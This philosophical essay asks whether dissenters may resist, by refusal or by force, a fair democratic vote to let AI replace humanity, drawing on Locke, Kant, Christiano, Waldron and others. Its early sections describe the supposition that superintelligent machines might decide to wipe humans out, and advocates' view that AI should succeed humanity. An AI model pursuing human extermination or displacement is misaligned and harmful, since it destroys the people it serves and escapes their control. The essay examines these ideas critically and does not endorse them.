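# Whether dissenters may forcibly resist a democratic decision for human replacement

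## What the question assumes about the vote, the replacement and the resistance

In human replacement, humanity ceases to exist or loses control over its own future, and AI systems take its place. Some researchers and technologists think this would be a good outcome. No country has voted on it, but if a democracy voted in favor, the losing side would have to decide whether a fair vote binds them and, if it does not, whether they may use force to stop what the majority has chosen. Political philosophers usually discuss these questions with far smaller stakes.

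In 2008 the computer scientist Hugo de Garis discussed a closely related problem in *The Artilect War*. He predicted that a dispute over "artilects", his word for machines far more intelligent than humans, would dominate this century's politics. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution and would treat the project almost as a religion. "Terrans" would oppose them. He expected the dispute to end in a war that killed billions of people. He based that figure on extending a curve of war deaths from the Napoleonic Wars onward, which is weak support for so large a number.

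De Garis gave the Terrans an argument for striking first. Artilects might come to see human beings as pests and wipe them out, which they could do easily. By building them, the Cosmists would risk the Terrans' lives as well as their own. The Terrans could not wait to see what the artilects did, because once the machines existed no human army could beat them. They would therefore conclude that killing a few million Cosmists was better than losing billions of people, seize power, and begin the killing before the machines were ready. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. De Garis was predicting what frightened people would do. He did not claim that they would be entitled to do it, and he described himself as highly ambivalent about building artilects.

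At the end of his talks, he also asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe humanity out. The results usually fell between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against. These figures don't measure how many people want humanity replaced, because the voters had come to hear a talk on the subject and were asked about accepting a risk. He took the even split as a reason to expect a more bitter war, but never asked whether a Terran who had lost a fair ballot by 60 to 40 might owe the winners anything.

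### Who favours replacement and who rejects it

The best-known advocate today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. His position is milder than the word "replacement" suggests. *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023) summarises a talk in which Sutton presented "AI succession" as the logical outcome of present research. He did not say that the machines would kill anyone, and he thought that a careful transition could give humanity a "comfortable retirement". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. The abstract of another of his talks, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, one to embrace with "courage,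 pride, and a sense of adventure". He went further when a Wall Street Journal writer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a programme around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humanity that people would want it to take over. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Sutton appeared in the second episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, where Faggella said the podcast aimed to work out "how we should define and create a worthy successor". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (28 May 2026), people from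 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. One researcher at a major AI company told the reporter afterwards that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Opposition is easier to find. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same symposium that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that Carson was in probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A Vox article cites Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which speaks of a duty "to remain profoundly human", and argues that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans could be worth less than their successors. People can also refuse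 replacement without any theory of value, just as they can prefer their own children to cleverer and kinder strangers without first proving that their children are better.

None of these advocates is campaigning for a referendum, and Sutton's argument leaves little room for one. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession would come because no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, because researchers will work out how intelligence functions, because they will not stop at the human level, and because the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. On that account nobody decides on succession, so nobody can be outvoted. But he also said in the same conversation that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Taken seriously, that remark is a problem for a majority that favours replacement, because its votes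 make the change voluntary only for the people who cast them.

### The running case

Suppose, then, that a country of ten million adults votes on replacement, and six million vote for it and four million against. The margin sits at the top of the range that de Garis found in his audiences. What the majority has chosen can take three forms:

- Version A: everyone is killed, including those who voted against.
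- Version B: births end, and the people now alive live out their lives.
- Version C: lives and births continue, but all public power passes permanently to AI.

The dissenters are those who voted against replacement and do not accept it for themselves. Someone who voted no and then decided to go along with the result is not a dissenter in this sense.

Some of the three versions are closer than others to what people propose. Sutton's comfortable retirement would fit version C, or version B if the retired generation is also the last. Version C has other defenders. In the comments on an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the essay's author supports handing decisions to AI systems provided they are smart, reflective and virtuous, and says that other ways of handing over might be very bad. One reader answered that control over one's own life is different from humanity's control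 over the largest questions, and that most people already have little political power. That is a fair point about how daily life might feel in version C, but it does not show that the dissenters lose nothing, because today's powerless citizen can still vote, organise, or hope that his children will do better at both. Version A has almost no open supporters, but it is the version the Terrans feared, and it shows the conflict between a majority's decision and a person's life most directly.

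Four assumptions make the vote as good as a vote can be. Officials count honestly. Both sides can speak, publish and organise, and voters know which version they are voting on. Every adult has one vote of equal weight. The mandate is lawful, meaning that the constitution allows the question to go to the people and requires the government to act on the answer. The assumption about equal votes also excludes AI systems from voting. A reader of the Forethought essay objected that if digital minds could vote, whoever controlled them could create as many voters as they liked, and the result would not show what the people wanted.

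The case leaves open whether replacement is a good idea or a terrible one, in order to isolate what the vote adds. It also doesn't cover everyone with a stake in the outcome. Children have no vote, and people in other countries, if the decision affected them, would have a separate complaint that nobody had asked them.

These assumptions deliberately favour the majority. A real attempt at replacement would probably be less democratic. A company might go ahead without a vote, or a government might act on a rigged or muddled ballot, and Vox reports that several of the rich technologists drawn to succession want to escape the control of democratic governments. Dissenters in those situations could object to how the decision was made without addressing its content. In the running case the vote is fair, so they have to object to the decision itself. If they may resist even then, they would have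 at least as good a claim where there had been no fair vote, but if they may not, it would not follow that they must also submit to a company that never held a vote.

### Refusal and force

"Resistance" covers acts that differ a great deal morally. A dissenter may refuse to do what the decision requires of him, by ignoring a summons, resigning from a post or leaving the country. He may obstruct those carrying out the decision by putting himself or a locked gate in their way, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. He may go further and damage property, putting out of use something the programme needs. Or he may use violence against people, which ranges from holding a guard back to killing him. Unlike damage to a machine, such violence raises the question of whether the person harmed is liable to defensive harm, meaning that harming him to stop what he is doing would not wrong him. Such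 violence is also no longer confined to forecasts like de Garis's, since people in the AI industry were attacked in 2026.

Forcible resistance here means physically preventing a decision from taking effect, so it includes obstruction, damage and violence. Refusal alone is not forcible, even when it is as effective as barricading a building. If the engineers and clerks a programme depends on all stay at home, the programme may stop, but nobody has physically prevented it from running.

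What the dissenters can achieve by refusing depends on the version. In version B, refusal can defeat the decision outright, since a couple who have a child have already undone part of it. The government could enforce the end of births on them only by acting on their bodies, and only then would they have to choose between giving way and using force. In version A, refusal gains time until somebody comes to kill them. In version C, nobody dies and families carry on as before, but peaceful non-cooperation by a minority is unlikely to achieve much, because the AI governs whether or not the dissenters acknowledge it. A dissenter who wants to stop the transfer of power may therefore consider force sooner than he would in version B.

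### Legitimacy, authority and the duties of compliance

Much confusion about votes comes from failing to distinguish what a government may do from what its citizens must do. Legitimacy is a government's moral permission to make and enforce a decision. Authority is the power to give people a moral duty to comply because a decision was made, whatever its merits. Not all writers use the two words this way, but the distinction matters more than which words are used for it.

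A hypothetical town votes 60 to 40 for a tax to build a swimming pool. Anna voted against it and still thinks the pool is a waste of money. If the council has legitimacy, it does nothing wrong when it sends her a bill or fines her for ignoring it. If the vote also has authority, Anna ought to pay because the town voted for the tax. If the proposal had lost by one vote, she would owe nothing, even though the pool would have been just as good or bad an idea. She may have other reasons to pay, such as fear of the fine or a wish to stay on good terms with her neighbours, but those do not come from the authority of the vote.

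The council could be permitted to collect the tax without Anna having a duty to pay it. Similarly, a boxer may hit his opponent, but the opponent has no duty to stand still. On this view of politics, the council may collect the tax and Anna may hide her money, and neither wrongs the other. Applied to human replacement, the view is alarming, because the government would be permitted to go ahead and the dissenters permitted to stop it, with no further moral basis for deciding who should give way. For the dissenters to have a duty to stand aside, the majority needs authority as well as legitimacy.

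Even if the decision has authority over Anna, what she must do is still open, because "complying" can mean three things. She may have a duty not to obstruct the decision, which forbids her to block the door of the tax office or destroy its records. She may have a duty to help carry it out, so that if she runs the payroll at a factory, she must deduct the tax from her colleagues' wages. And she may have a duty to submit to it herself by letting the town take her money. She can have one of these duties without the others. If Anna has a conscientious objection to the tax, she might be entitled to resign from the payroll office and still have to pay her own share. If the bill would take the money she needs for her child's medicine, she might be justified in not paying it, but that would not give her a right to stop the town from collecting from everyone else.

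In version A these duties differ greatly. Submitting means letting oneself be killed, while helping might mean guarding the place where it happens or signing the order. A duty not to obstruct would require a dissenter to stand by while others died, including people who voted yes and still want to die, people who voted no, and children who did not vote. One can consistently hold that he must not stop consenting adults from giving up their lives but need not give up his own. The duties are harder to separate in version C. A government either keeps public power or hands it over, so dissenters can keep their share of self-rule only if the majority also keeps the share it voted to give away.

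Whether the dissenters may use force against the decision is a separate question from whether the fairness of the procedure obliges them not to. Force may be wrong even if the vote creates no duty, because it would fail or would injure people who have done nothing to deserve it. A duty created by the vote may still give way, as a promise does when keeping it would lead to someone's death. How strong a reason the dissenters would need to use force therefore depends on how much a fair vote can bind them.

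## Why a fair vote might bind those who lose it

An argument for compliance has to work on people who think the majority has made a terrible mistake. The better arguments allow that the majority may be wrong, and appeal to what the dissenters owe to fellow citizens who disagree with them. Telling the dissenters that replacement is a good idea won't help, since they have heard the case for it and voted no. Telling them that six million people are probably right won't help much either. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a very large electorate will almost certainly be right. But voters who follow the same campaign don't judge independently. And if the theorem did apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, the losers would have reason to change their minds as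 well as to obey.

### Disagreement among equals

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) starts from the fact that people disagree about rights as deeply as they do about taxes. He imagines a society with working elections and courts, in which most citizens care about rights but differ in good faith about what rights people have. Some of their disagreements, such as those over the meaning of *Hamlet*, never need a national decision, but others do because people have to act together. Waldron rejects the rule that a majority's decision should stand unless it violates someone's rights, because the citizens disagree about what those rights are, and anyone who tried to apply the rule would restart the disagreement.

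He then imagines a citizen who has lost the vote and asks why these people should decide for her, and why a bare majority of them is enough. He answers that millions of others could make the same complaint, and that each person gets the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. He argues that majority rule does this better than any alternative because it favours neither outcome in advance and gives every opinion as much weight as equality allows.

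Waldron's examples make it harder for a dissenter to accept all this for ordinary laws but exempt a vote on ending human life. He includes abortion among the questions that citizens should settle through elected legislatures, even though some of them believe that a permissive law allows the killing of innocent people. He was writing about courts and did not discuss rebels. But if nine appointed judges have no claim to overrule the voters' representatives, dissenters with no official role would seem to have even less.

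In *Democracy and Disobedience*, Peter Singer (1973) gives the loser a more personal reason to accept the result. When people must share one arrangement and each insists on their own, each in effect claims to be dictator over the rest, and those claims cannot all succeed. An equal vote is a fair compromise because everyone gives up this claim on condition that the others do too. A loser who turns to force reasserts the claim while still benefiting from the others' having given it up.

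In *Practical Ethics*, Singer compares voters to cowboys who settle matters of honour by playing poker instead of shooting each other. The wrong man may win, but the cowboys still do better than those who shoot. Singer thinks that one vote each is the only division of power everyone could accept, and that people who abandon it will probably be ruled by whoever has the most force. De Garis's war between Terrans and Cosmists would be an extreme case of settling a dispute by force instead of by vote.

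According to the summary of the book in Harrison's *Democracy* (1998), Singer also holds that people who take part in a democratic procedure incur an obligation to accept its results. Similarly, a man who has let his friends buy him drinks all evening cannot decently refuse to buy a round because he never agreed to. The dissenters campaigned and voted, and if they had won by six million votes to four million, they would have expected the other side to accept the result.

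Dissenters also can't easily argue that the stakes were too high for a vote. Some advocates of replacement believe that AI successors would achieve far more than humanity ever could, and had those advocates lost, they could have used the same argument to justify going ahead by force. The dissenters need a reason that applies only to their side. The most obvious one is that in versions A and B the majority would be acting on the dissenters' own lives and bodies.

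Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, has developed the most detailed account of what is wrong with overriding a vote. He published a version of it in *The authority of democracy* (2004), expanded it in his book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), and restated its foundations in reply to his critics. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, and the purpose of a political society is to advance them equally through law and policy.
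2. People disagree about what this requires, and each of them has a fallible and biased view of his own interests and other people's.
3. It is therefore not enough for a society to treat people as equals by a standard that only some of them accept. They must all be able to see that it does so. Christiano calls this "public equality".
4. When people disagree about laws that they have to share, only an equal say for each of them satisfies public equality.
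5. Someone who disobeys the result because he thinks it unjust claims a greater say than the others have. He treats them publicly as his inferiors.

The last step holds even if the disobedient citizen is right about the law. Other people also believe they are right, and they still accept an equal say. Christiano ranks public equality above the ideas of justice that citizens disagree about, because it is the only form of equality they can all recognise. On this view, a dissenter who disables the equipment for replacement wrongs the six million even if he hurts none of them, because he makes his own judgement count for more than all of theirs.

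Some philosophers deny that any vote can bind the people who lose it. Michael Huemer, who thinks that no state has authority over its citizens, describes a group in a bar who discuss the bill and vote that one man should pay for everybody's drinks. The man doesn't owe the money, however fair the discussion was. Defenders of democracy can reply that drinkers are able to pay for themselves, whereas citizens cannot each have their own tax system or property law. That is a good reply, but it makes the authority of a vote depend on whether people really have to live under one decision. They do have to share a government, though it is much less clear that they have to share a decision about whether each of them goes on living.

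The dissenters may also object that they never agreed to put replacement to a vote. A second vote on whether to hold the first would face the same objection, and so on. Christiano raised this regress against Waldron, who answered that Christiano had not shown it to be vicious. In practice, people stop at whatever procedure they already share. In the running case, that procedure is a constitution allowing a vote on replacement, so the dissenters cannot complain that they were cheated, though they can still complain that the majority had no right to decide the question.

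### Kant on the missing judge

Immanuel Kant came to a stricter conclusion than any of these democrats. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he called resistance to the supreme legislative power the worst crime in a commonwealth, even when the ruler had betrayed his people's trust. He argued that if the people think the ruler has acted unjustly and the ruler disagrees, somebody must decide between them, and neither side can judge its own case. Any higher authority that settled the dispute would be the real ruler, and the people could quarrel with it in the same way. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant added that no constitution could contain a right to resist its highest authority, because that authority would then not be the highest.

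The absence of a judge matters because, in Kant's view, people without a public authority have no secure rights at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the political theorist Anna Stilz builds an argument for democracy on this view. Even conscientious people who define and enforce their own rights impose their private will on others who disagree. They can avoid this only by living under a shared law that comes from and applies to all of them. A dissenter who stops replacement by force would thus not only break a law but also return everyone, including his allies, to a condition where rights depend on who is stronger.

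Kant forbids obstruction and violence, but he does not require anyone to help kill their neighbours. He defended the freedom to criticise the ruler in print, allowed a parliament to refuse the government's demands, and held that nobody should obey a command to do something wrong in itself. He also did not champion majorities. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he called democracy a kind of despotism, by which he meant a system where everyone rules directly over each person. "All" then decide against people who do not agree, four million of them in the running case, so the decision is not really made by all.

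Kant's argument also assumes a lawful order that resistance would destroy. Version C has one, since the AI would make laws and settle disputes. By Kant's reasoning, the dissenters would have to obey first the government that hands over power and then the AI that receives it. In version A, the government ends the lawful order and kills everyone in it. Kant's *Anthropology* (1798) distinguishes despotism, which has law and force without freedom, from barbarism, which has force alone. Later Kantians such as Arthur Ripstein use this distinction to argue that a regime that murders its own subjects is no longer a state in Kant's sense. If they are right, Kant's argument doesn't protect such a regime from resistance. Read literally, however, Kant's text allows the dissenters in version A to refuse to take part in the killing but not to fight it.

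### Socrates and the conscript

Plato's *Crito* extends the duty to submit to accepting one's own execution. In 399 BC an Athenian jury of about 500 men convicted Socrates of impiety and corrupting the young, and sentenced him to death. According to Plato's *Apology*, he would have been acquitted if thirty jurors had switched their votes. His friend Crito offers to bribe his way out of prison and find him refuge in Thessaly, but Socrates refuses.

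Socrates explains why he won't run away by imagining what the Laws of Athens would say to him if he did. They would say that no city can survive if private citizens set aside its verdicts, and that they made possible his parents' marriage and his own education. For seventy years he could have taken his property and left, and by staying he has in effect agreed either to persuade the city or to obey it. The Laws would grant that the jurors have wronged him, but say he must not repay one wrong with another.

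Crito had proposed that Socrates slip away without violence. By refusing, Socrates accepted a duty to submit to the sentence himself, which goes well beyond a duty not to obstruct it. But he did not accept a duty to help. In the *Apology* he recalls that the Thirty, a group of oligarchs who briefly ruled Athens, ordered him and four other men to fetch Leon of Salamis for execution. Socrates went home while the others went to get Leon. He also told his jurors that if they released him on condition that he give up philosophy, he would disobey them. A dissenter who followed his example in version A would go to his own death but refuse to bring anyone else to be killed.

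Socrates' reasons for obeying do not transfer easily to the dissenters. He dies so that Athens can remain a city of laws, and he expects his friends to bring up his sons there. The Laws object to escape chiefly because it would destroy the city, but in version A obedience destroys it. Socrates had also had a trial, whereas nobody has accused the dissenters of anything. His tacit agreement can be taken to include the death penalty because anyone who spends his life in Athens can be expected to know that its courts impose it, but nobody who settles in a democracy supposes that they are agreeing to the extinction of its citizens.

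Conscription is a better precedent, because modern democracies have used it and many people accept it. Governments have drafted men who voted against both the war and the draft, and sent them to die. In 1918 the United States Supreme Court upheld the draft, reasoning that a just government has duties to its citizens and that they owe it military service in return when the country needs it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had given the underlying reason in *The Social Contract* (1762), which is that people form a state to preserve their lives and must accept some risk to do so. In his view, someone who has lived safely because others were ready to die for him should be ready to die for them.

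In April 1942 the Canadian government held a vote asking the country to release it from a promise not to conscript men for service overseas. Nearly two-thirds of voters agreed, but in Quebec more than 70 per cent voted no. Many French Canadians believed that the government had made the promise to them in particular, and that the rest of the country could not vote it away. The government did not send conscripts overseas until late 1944, and only about 2,500 of them reached units at the front before the war in Europe ended. Many of those who lost the vote never accepted that the majority had this power over other people's lives.

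How far this precedent supports replacement depends on what made conscription acceptable. A conscript faces a risk of death, often a small one, while version A is certain to kill every dissenter. That difference matters, but it cannot be the whole answer, because armies sometimes order a rearguard to hold a position where almost everyone will die. The purpose of the sacrifice matters more, and the rearguard dies so that the others can escape and the country can survive. Rousseau's reason for accepting the risk was that it helps preserve the people who share it, but none of them would survive version A.

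Supporters of replacement could answer that something does survive. The researcher who told Vox that the human spirit would live on in AI systems might say that the dissenters die so that their community can continue in another form. But the conscript's duty rests on reciprocity. He protects people who have protected him or would take their turn, and the AI successors have never risked anything for the dissenters. The majority also believes that these successors continue the community, but the dissenters do not, whereas even a conscript who opposes a war can see that he is defending his neighbours.

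Nobody has to die under Version B, so in one respect it requires less than a draft does. But people would have to give up having children, which many would find harder than a year of military service. The comparison with a draft also fails for the same reason as before, because the sacrifice does not preserve the community that demands it.

In version C the community survives but gives up its self-government, which conscripts have often fought to keep, so surrender is a closer comparison than conscription. When a lawful government surrenders, its soldiers must lay down their arms even if they would rather fight on. Governments usually surrender because defeat is close and further fighting would waste lives, whereas the majority in version C gives up power that no enemy is about to take. Still, soldiers normally may not decide for themselves whether a surrender was necessary, which gives the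 majority some support for saying that dissenters have a duty not to obstruct.

Conscription gives the least support to a duty to help carry out the decision. Britain's Military Service Act of 1916 introduced compulsory service during a desperate war but allowed exemptions for men with a conscientious objection to fighting. If a country can excuse a man from killing enemy soldiers who threaten it, it has no good reason to make a dissenter help kill fellow citizens who threaten nobody.

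### Where the theories set their limits

Defenders of democratic authority accept that it has limits. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Daniel Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind the people subject to them. He values democratic procedures because they let citizens coordinate on common rules without any of them being subject to another's greater power.

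Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a vote has authority because it realises public equality, so a decision that clearly violates public equality has no authority. An assembly makes such a decision when it knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, which he says "annuls any obligation or duty to obey". Ordinary injustice does not remove a decision's authority. A majority may adopt an unjust tax system and still bind those who voted against it, so long as it has not publicly treated some of them as inferiors.

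The duty to respect a democratic vote can be outweighed or can disappear, and the difference affects what the dissenters owe. If a democracy votes for an aggressive war, a citizen may have a duty to respect the vote and a stronger duty to oppose the war because of what it will do to people abroad. His duty to the majority is then outweighed but still exists. If the majority votes to strip some citizens of their rights, Christiano thinks that the duty disappears. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objects that a democratic decision should always keep some weight, however unjust it is. Christiano answers that if a legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in the next election or two, the ban would plainly have no authority. Yet if every democratic decision had weight of its own, one person's loss of one or two votes could hardly outweigh it. He compares the value of democracy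 to that of pleasure, which is good for its own sake but may be worth nothing when a sadist enjoys it.

If Brettschneider is right, obstruction is a wrong that the dissenters have strong reasons to commit, and they should do as little of it as they can. If Christiano is right, they owe the majority no deference on a decision that violates public equality, though they would still owe restraint to anyone they might hurt.

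#### Version A

Version A is an odd case for a theory of equality because it treats everyone alike, killing the six million along with the four million. But Christiano's first principle is the equal *advancement* of interests, and killing everyone does not advance the interests of people who want to live. He also thinks that people who disagree about how to live should each be free to follow their own view. His list of protected liberties does not include life separately, but people must be alive to exercise any of them. If a majority loses its authority by taking away one citizen's vote, it would be very strange for it to keep that authority while killing four million people.

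On Christiano's account, then, the dissenters have no duty to submit or to help, and the vote gives them no duty to stand aside while others are killed against their will. They should leave alone those members of the majority who still want to die, because these people have consented to their own deaths. That reason would apply even if there had never been a vote.

Waldron says in a footnote that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin convinced him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not decide by majority vote who goes overboard, though they may vote to choose between general rules, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest. Version A is a general rule that singles nobody out, so the footnote could be read literally as permitting it, but people in a lifeboat need a rule because somebody has to go, and the ten million are not in that position. Waldron also assumes a society that accepts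 that individuals have interests which others may not deny them merely for convenience, and he says his argument may fail without this assumption. If a majority voted to kill the minority, that would cast serious doubt on whether their society accepts this.

The duty Singer defends also has exceptions. He thinks people should disobey a genuine majority decision only in extreme circumstances, but he accepts that a decision can be so appalling that coercion against it is justified. If version A does not qualify, it is hard to see what would. His compromise also offers losers a peaceful society in which they can try to win the next vote, but they cannot benefit from that if they are dead. A reissue of his 1973 book, due in September 2027, will include a new foreword on how his thinking has developed.

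#### Version B

Waldron's argument applies to matters on which people must act together. It does not cover version B, because couples who want children do not prevent other couples from having none. The majority does need everyone's cooperation, since every birth undoes part of its decision, but that does not show that the country needs a common rule. A majority that wants everyone to share its religion also needs everyone's cooperation, and liberal democracies do not treat that as a reason to compel unbelievers.

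Christiano's theory gives a similar answer. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) lists freedom of private pursuits among the rights that public equality protects, and Christiano includes privacy. Whether to have a child is about as private a matter as there is, even though it affects others. Governments do regulate some of those effects, and a majority could no doubt withdraw public money from fertility clinics. The dissenters would have a duty not to obstruct that, and could not force unwilling doctors to treat them. But they would have no duty to submit to sterilisation or help sterilise anyone else.

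Another difficulty is that voters may have unequal stakes. Christiano thinks that equal votes are clearly just when people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. In version B, a man of seventy with grown-up children gives up very little, while a woman of twenty-five who wants a family gives up a great deal, yet each has one vote. This does not automatically make the vote unfair, because Christiano treats equal stakes as sufficient for a fair vote, not as necessary. But the man cannot tell the woman that he has accepted the same burden he is asking her to bear.

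#### Version C

The case for compliance is strongest in version C, because a country cannot both keep public power and hand it over. It therefore needs the settlement that Waldron describes and the compromise that Singer describes. Their arguments support a duty not to obstruct the transfer, and probably a duty to obey the ordinary laws that the AI then makes. They give less support to a duty to help with the transfer. An official who will not hand over his department's powers can resign, and the decision will still stand.

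Christiano's limit, however, counts against a duty to obey the vote in version C, because the majority violates the core of democratic rights by abolishing them. Its members could reply that they abolish everyone's rights, including their own, and leave no human above any other. But Christiano argues that people need an equal say to correct for the biases of others, to feel at home in the world they live in, and to have others affirm them as equals. An AI might be less biased than any electorate, which would weaken the first reason, but the second would still apply to a citizen who has no part in shaping the world he lives in. Viehoff's account raises a similar problem. Voting lets citizens escape each other's greater power, but here they would all be subject to the AI's.

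Waldron could respond that this is one more disagreement about rights, to be settled by a vote like the others. He mentions with approval that New Zealand's legislature changed its electoral system in 1993, so he accepts that a vote can change voting arrangements. But New Zealanders went on voting under the new system. He assumes that citizens keep reviewing their institutions and repair them when they prove unfair, and after version C they would have no institutions to review. How much this objection matters depends on whether an irreversible decision can bind the losers at all.

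The dissenters might also describe themselves as a persistent minority, Christiano's term for a group that never or almost never gets its way in votes. He thinks the existence of such a group undercuts an assembly's authority. One defeat, however large, does not make a group a persistent minority, but the dissenters have a better claim if they come from a region or a people that always loses, as French Canadians sometimes felt they did. As a remedy, Christiano proposes partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. In version C, that could mean a self-governing region for people who do not want to live under the AI. A majority that refused even to discuss such a region would find it harder to say it had treated the dissenters as equals.

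Christiano does not conclude that a minority gains authority when the majority loses it. He would let a court strike down the decision if experience showed that courts reliably protect public equality. If a majority might violate a minority's rights, he writes, it is hard to see how giving power to "an even smaller minority" would reliably help. He also thinks that only the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations would defeat a democracy's authority as a whole. Dissenters entitled to defy the transfer of power in version C would therefore still owe taxes to the government carrying it out, and would have no right to govern the six million in its place.

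## Locke and Hobbes on what no majority may take

Christiano's limit on majorities rests on equality, while an older argument rests on the source of a majority's power. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), held that a government has only the powers people gave it, and that they gave it those powers in trust, for their own preservation. If people never gave a majority the power to kill those it governs, a vote to do so has no authority, however fair the count.

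### A power nobody could hand over

Locke thinks a dissenter must accept a majority decision if his only complaint is that he voted against it. In what Locke calls the state of nature, people live without a government and each person enforces his own rights. They leave it by agreeing to form one community, and in sections 95 to 99 of the Second Treatise Locke argues that anyone who makes this agreement has also agreed to accept defeat in a vote. He reasons that a single body can move only one way, and must go where the greater force, the majority, carries it. The community can't require unanimity, because illness, business and disagreement would keep a large assembly from ever reaching it. And a member who obeyed only the decisions he liked would not be bound by the agreement at all.

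Locke limits a legislature's power to what its members could give it. In section 6 he writes that people in the state of nature are free, but not free to destroy themselves, because God made them and owns them. For the same reason they may not kill one another, except to punish an offender or when their own survival is at stake. In section 23 he adds that nobody can give more power than he has, so a man who may not take his own life cannot give anyone else power over it. Section 135 applies this to government. A legislature holds only the joint power of its members. None of them had arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, so the legislature has no such power either and can never have a right to destroy its subjects.

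On Locke's premises, people who each lack the right to kill a neighbour do not acquire it by voting together, however many of them there are. Even a unanimous vote would fail, because the voters could not authorise their own deaths. Locke also holds that people who join a community give the majority all the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite", and they unite to preserve their lives, liberties and possessions. He says in section 131 that no rational creature can be supposed to change his condition in order to be worse off. The consent that binds a dissenter to pay a tax therefore does not extend to his execution.

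This is a stronger complaint than saying the majority has used its power badly, because it denies that the majority had the power at all. Shareholders have to live with a foolish investment by a company's directors, but if the directors vote to sell a shareholder's house, the sale is void even if they followed correct procedure.

Locke accepted that governments may hang murderers and send soldiers into battle. He thought that a murderer forfeits his life by his crime. In section 139, he says that an officer may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and may hang him for refusing, but may not take a penny of his money. The officer has this power over the soldier's life only because the army and the country need it to survive. Rousseau's defence of conscription has the same limit. The dissenters in version A have committed no crime, and their deaths would preserve nobody.

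Supporters of replacement might argue that making way for a greater intelligence meets Locke's exception in section 6, where he says that a man may not destroy himself, or any creature he owns, unless "some nobler use than its bare preservation" requires it. But "its" most naturally refers to the creature, such as an ox that its owner slaughters for food. The passage contains a more serious problem for the dissenters. Locke argues that people with similar faculties cannot exist for one another's use in the way he thought animals exist for ours. That argument would not cover AI systems with far greater faculties, and it is not obvious what he could say to them on our behalf, except that humans belong to God. The vote, however, is an act of human beings. The six million are the dissenters' equals whatever the machines turn out to be, and Locke denies that equals may dispose of each other.

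### Trust, heaven and the courts

Locke describes political power as a trust. The people hand over power for a purpose, and a legislature that plainly neglects or opposes that purpose forfeits the power. In section 222, Locke says that legislators who try to destroy the people's property, a word he uses for lives and liberties as well as possessions, put themselves in a "state of war" with the people. He means that the legislators have used or threatened force without right, so their victims no longer owe them obedience and may respond with force. The victims may also resist before the harm is done. In section 220, Locke says that telling people they may act like free men once they are in chains is closer to mockery than relief.

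Locke expected people to put up with ordinary bad government, including great mistakes and many wrong laws, and usually to rebel only after a long series of abuses had made their rulers' intentions plain. In the running case, the government's intentions were printed on the ballot, so nobody has to infer them from a series of abuses.

In section 168 Locke accepts that no judge on earth can settle a dispute between a legislature and its people over whether the government has broken its trust. He says that the people may then "appeal to heaven", a phrase he takes from the biblical story of Jephthah, who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then led his army against them. To appeal to heaven is to fight, and to answer to God for whether one was right to do so. Kant later argued that the lack of such a judge means the people may never resist. Locke rejected the objection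 that resistance leads to bloodshed, because the same reasoning would forbid honest men to fight pirates. In section 228 he compares the peace kept by submission to the peace in the cave of the man-eating giant Polyphemus, where he imagines Ulysses urging his trapped crew to stay quiet and be eaten.

Locke does forbid people to use force where the law offers a remedy. In section 207 he compares two thieves. If a man with a sword stops me on the highway and demands my purse, I may kill him, even if the purse holds less than twelve pence. If another man, whom I asked to hold a hundred pounds while I got off my horse, refuses to return it and draws his sword to keep it, I may not even hurt him, though he has done me far more damage. A court can get me my hundred pounds, but the highwayman gives me no time to reach a court, and no court could bring me back to life.

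On Locke's account, the dissenters must therefore go to court before they use force, and they have no case for force as long as a court has suspended the programme and the government obeys. But the running case assumes a lawful mandate, so an honest judge may well find that the constitution permits what the majority has chosen. Section 20 suggests that such a hearing would not satisfy Locke. He says there that violence is still violence when officials appointed to administer justice commit it, because the purpose of law is to protect the innocent. He had corrupt judges in mind, and this judge is only applying a terrible constitution, but the dissenters are in just as much danger. In version B the test gives mixed results. A fine for an unauthorised birth resembles the hundred pounds, since a court could order the government to repay it, but a forced sterilisation is closer to the highwayman's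 threat.

### When the people break their own trust

Everything so far concerns rulers who betray a people. In the running case, a majority of the people makes the decision and the government carries it out. Locke asks in section 240 who shall judge whether a ruler has broken his trust, and answers that the people shall, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may judge the deputy's work. In section 242 he considers a dispute between a prince and some of the people, and names the whole body of the people as the proper umpire. In the running case the people have already judged, so dissenters who appealed to this umpire would be asking for a ruling from the majority that had just defeated them.

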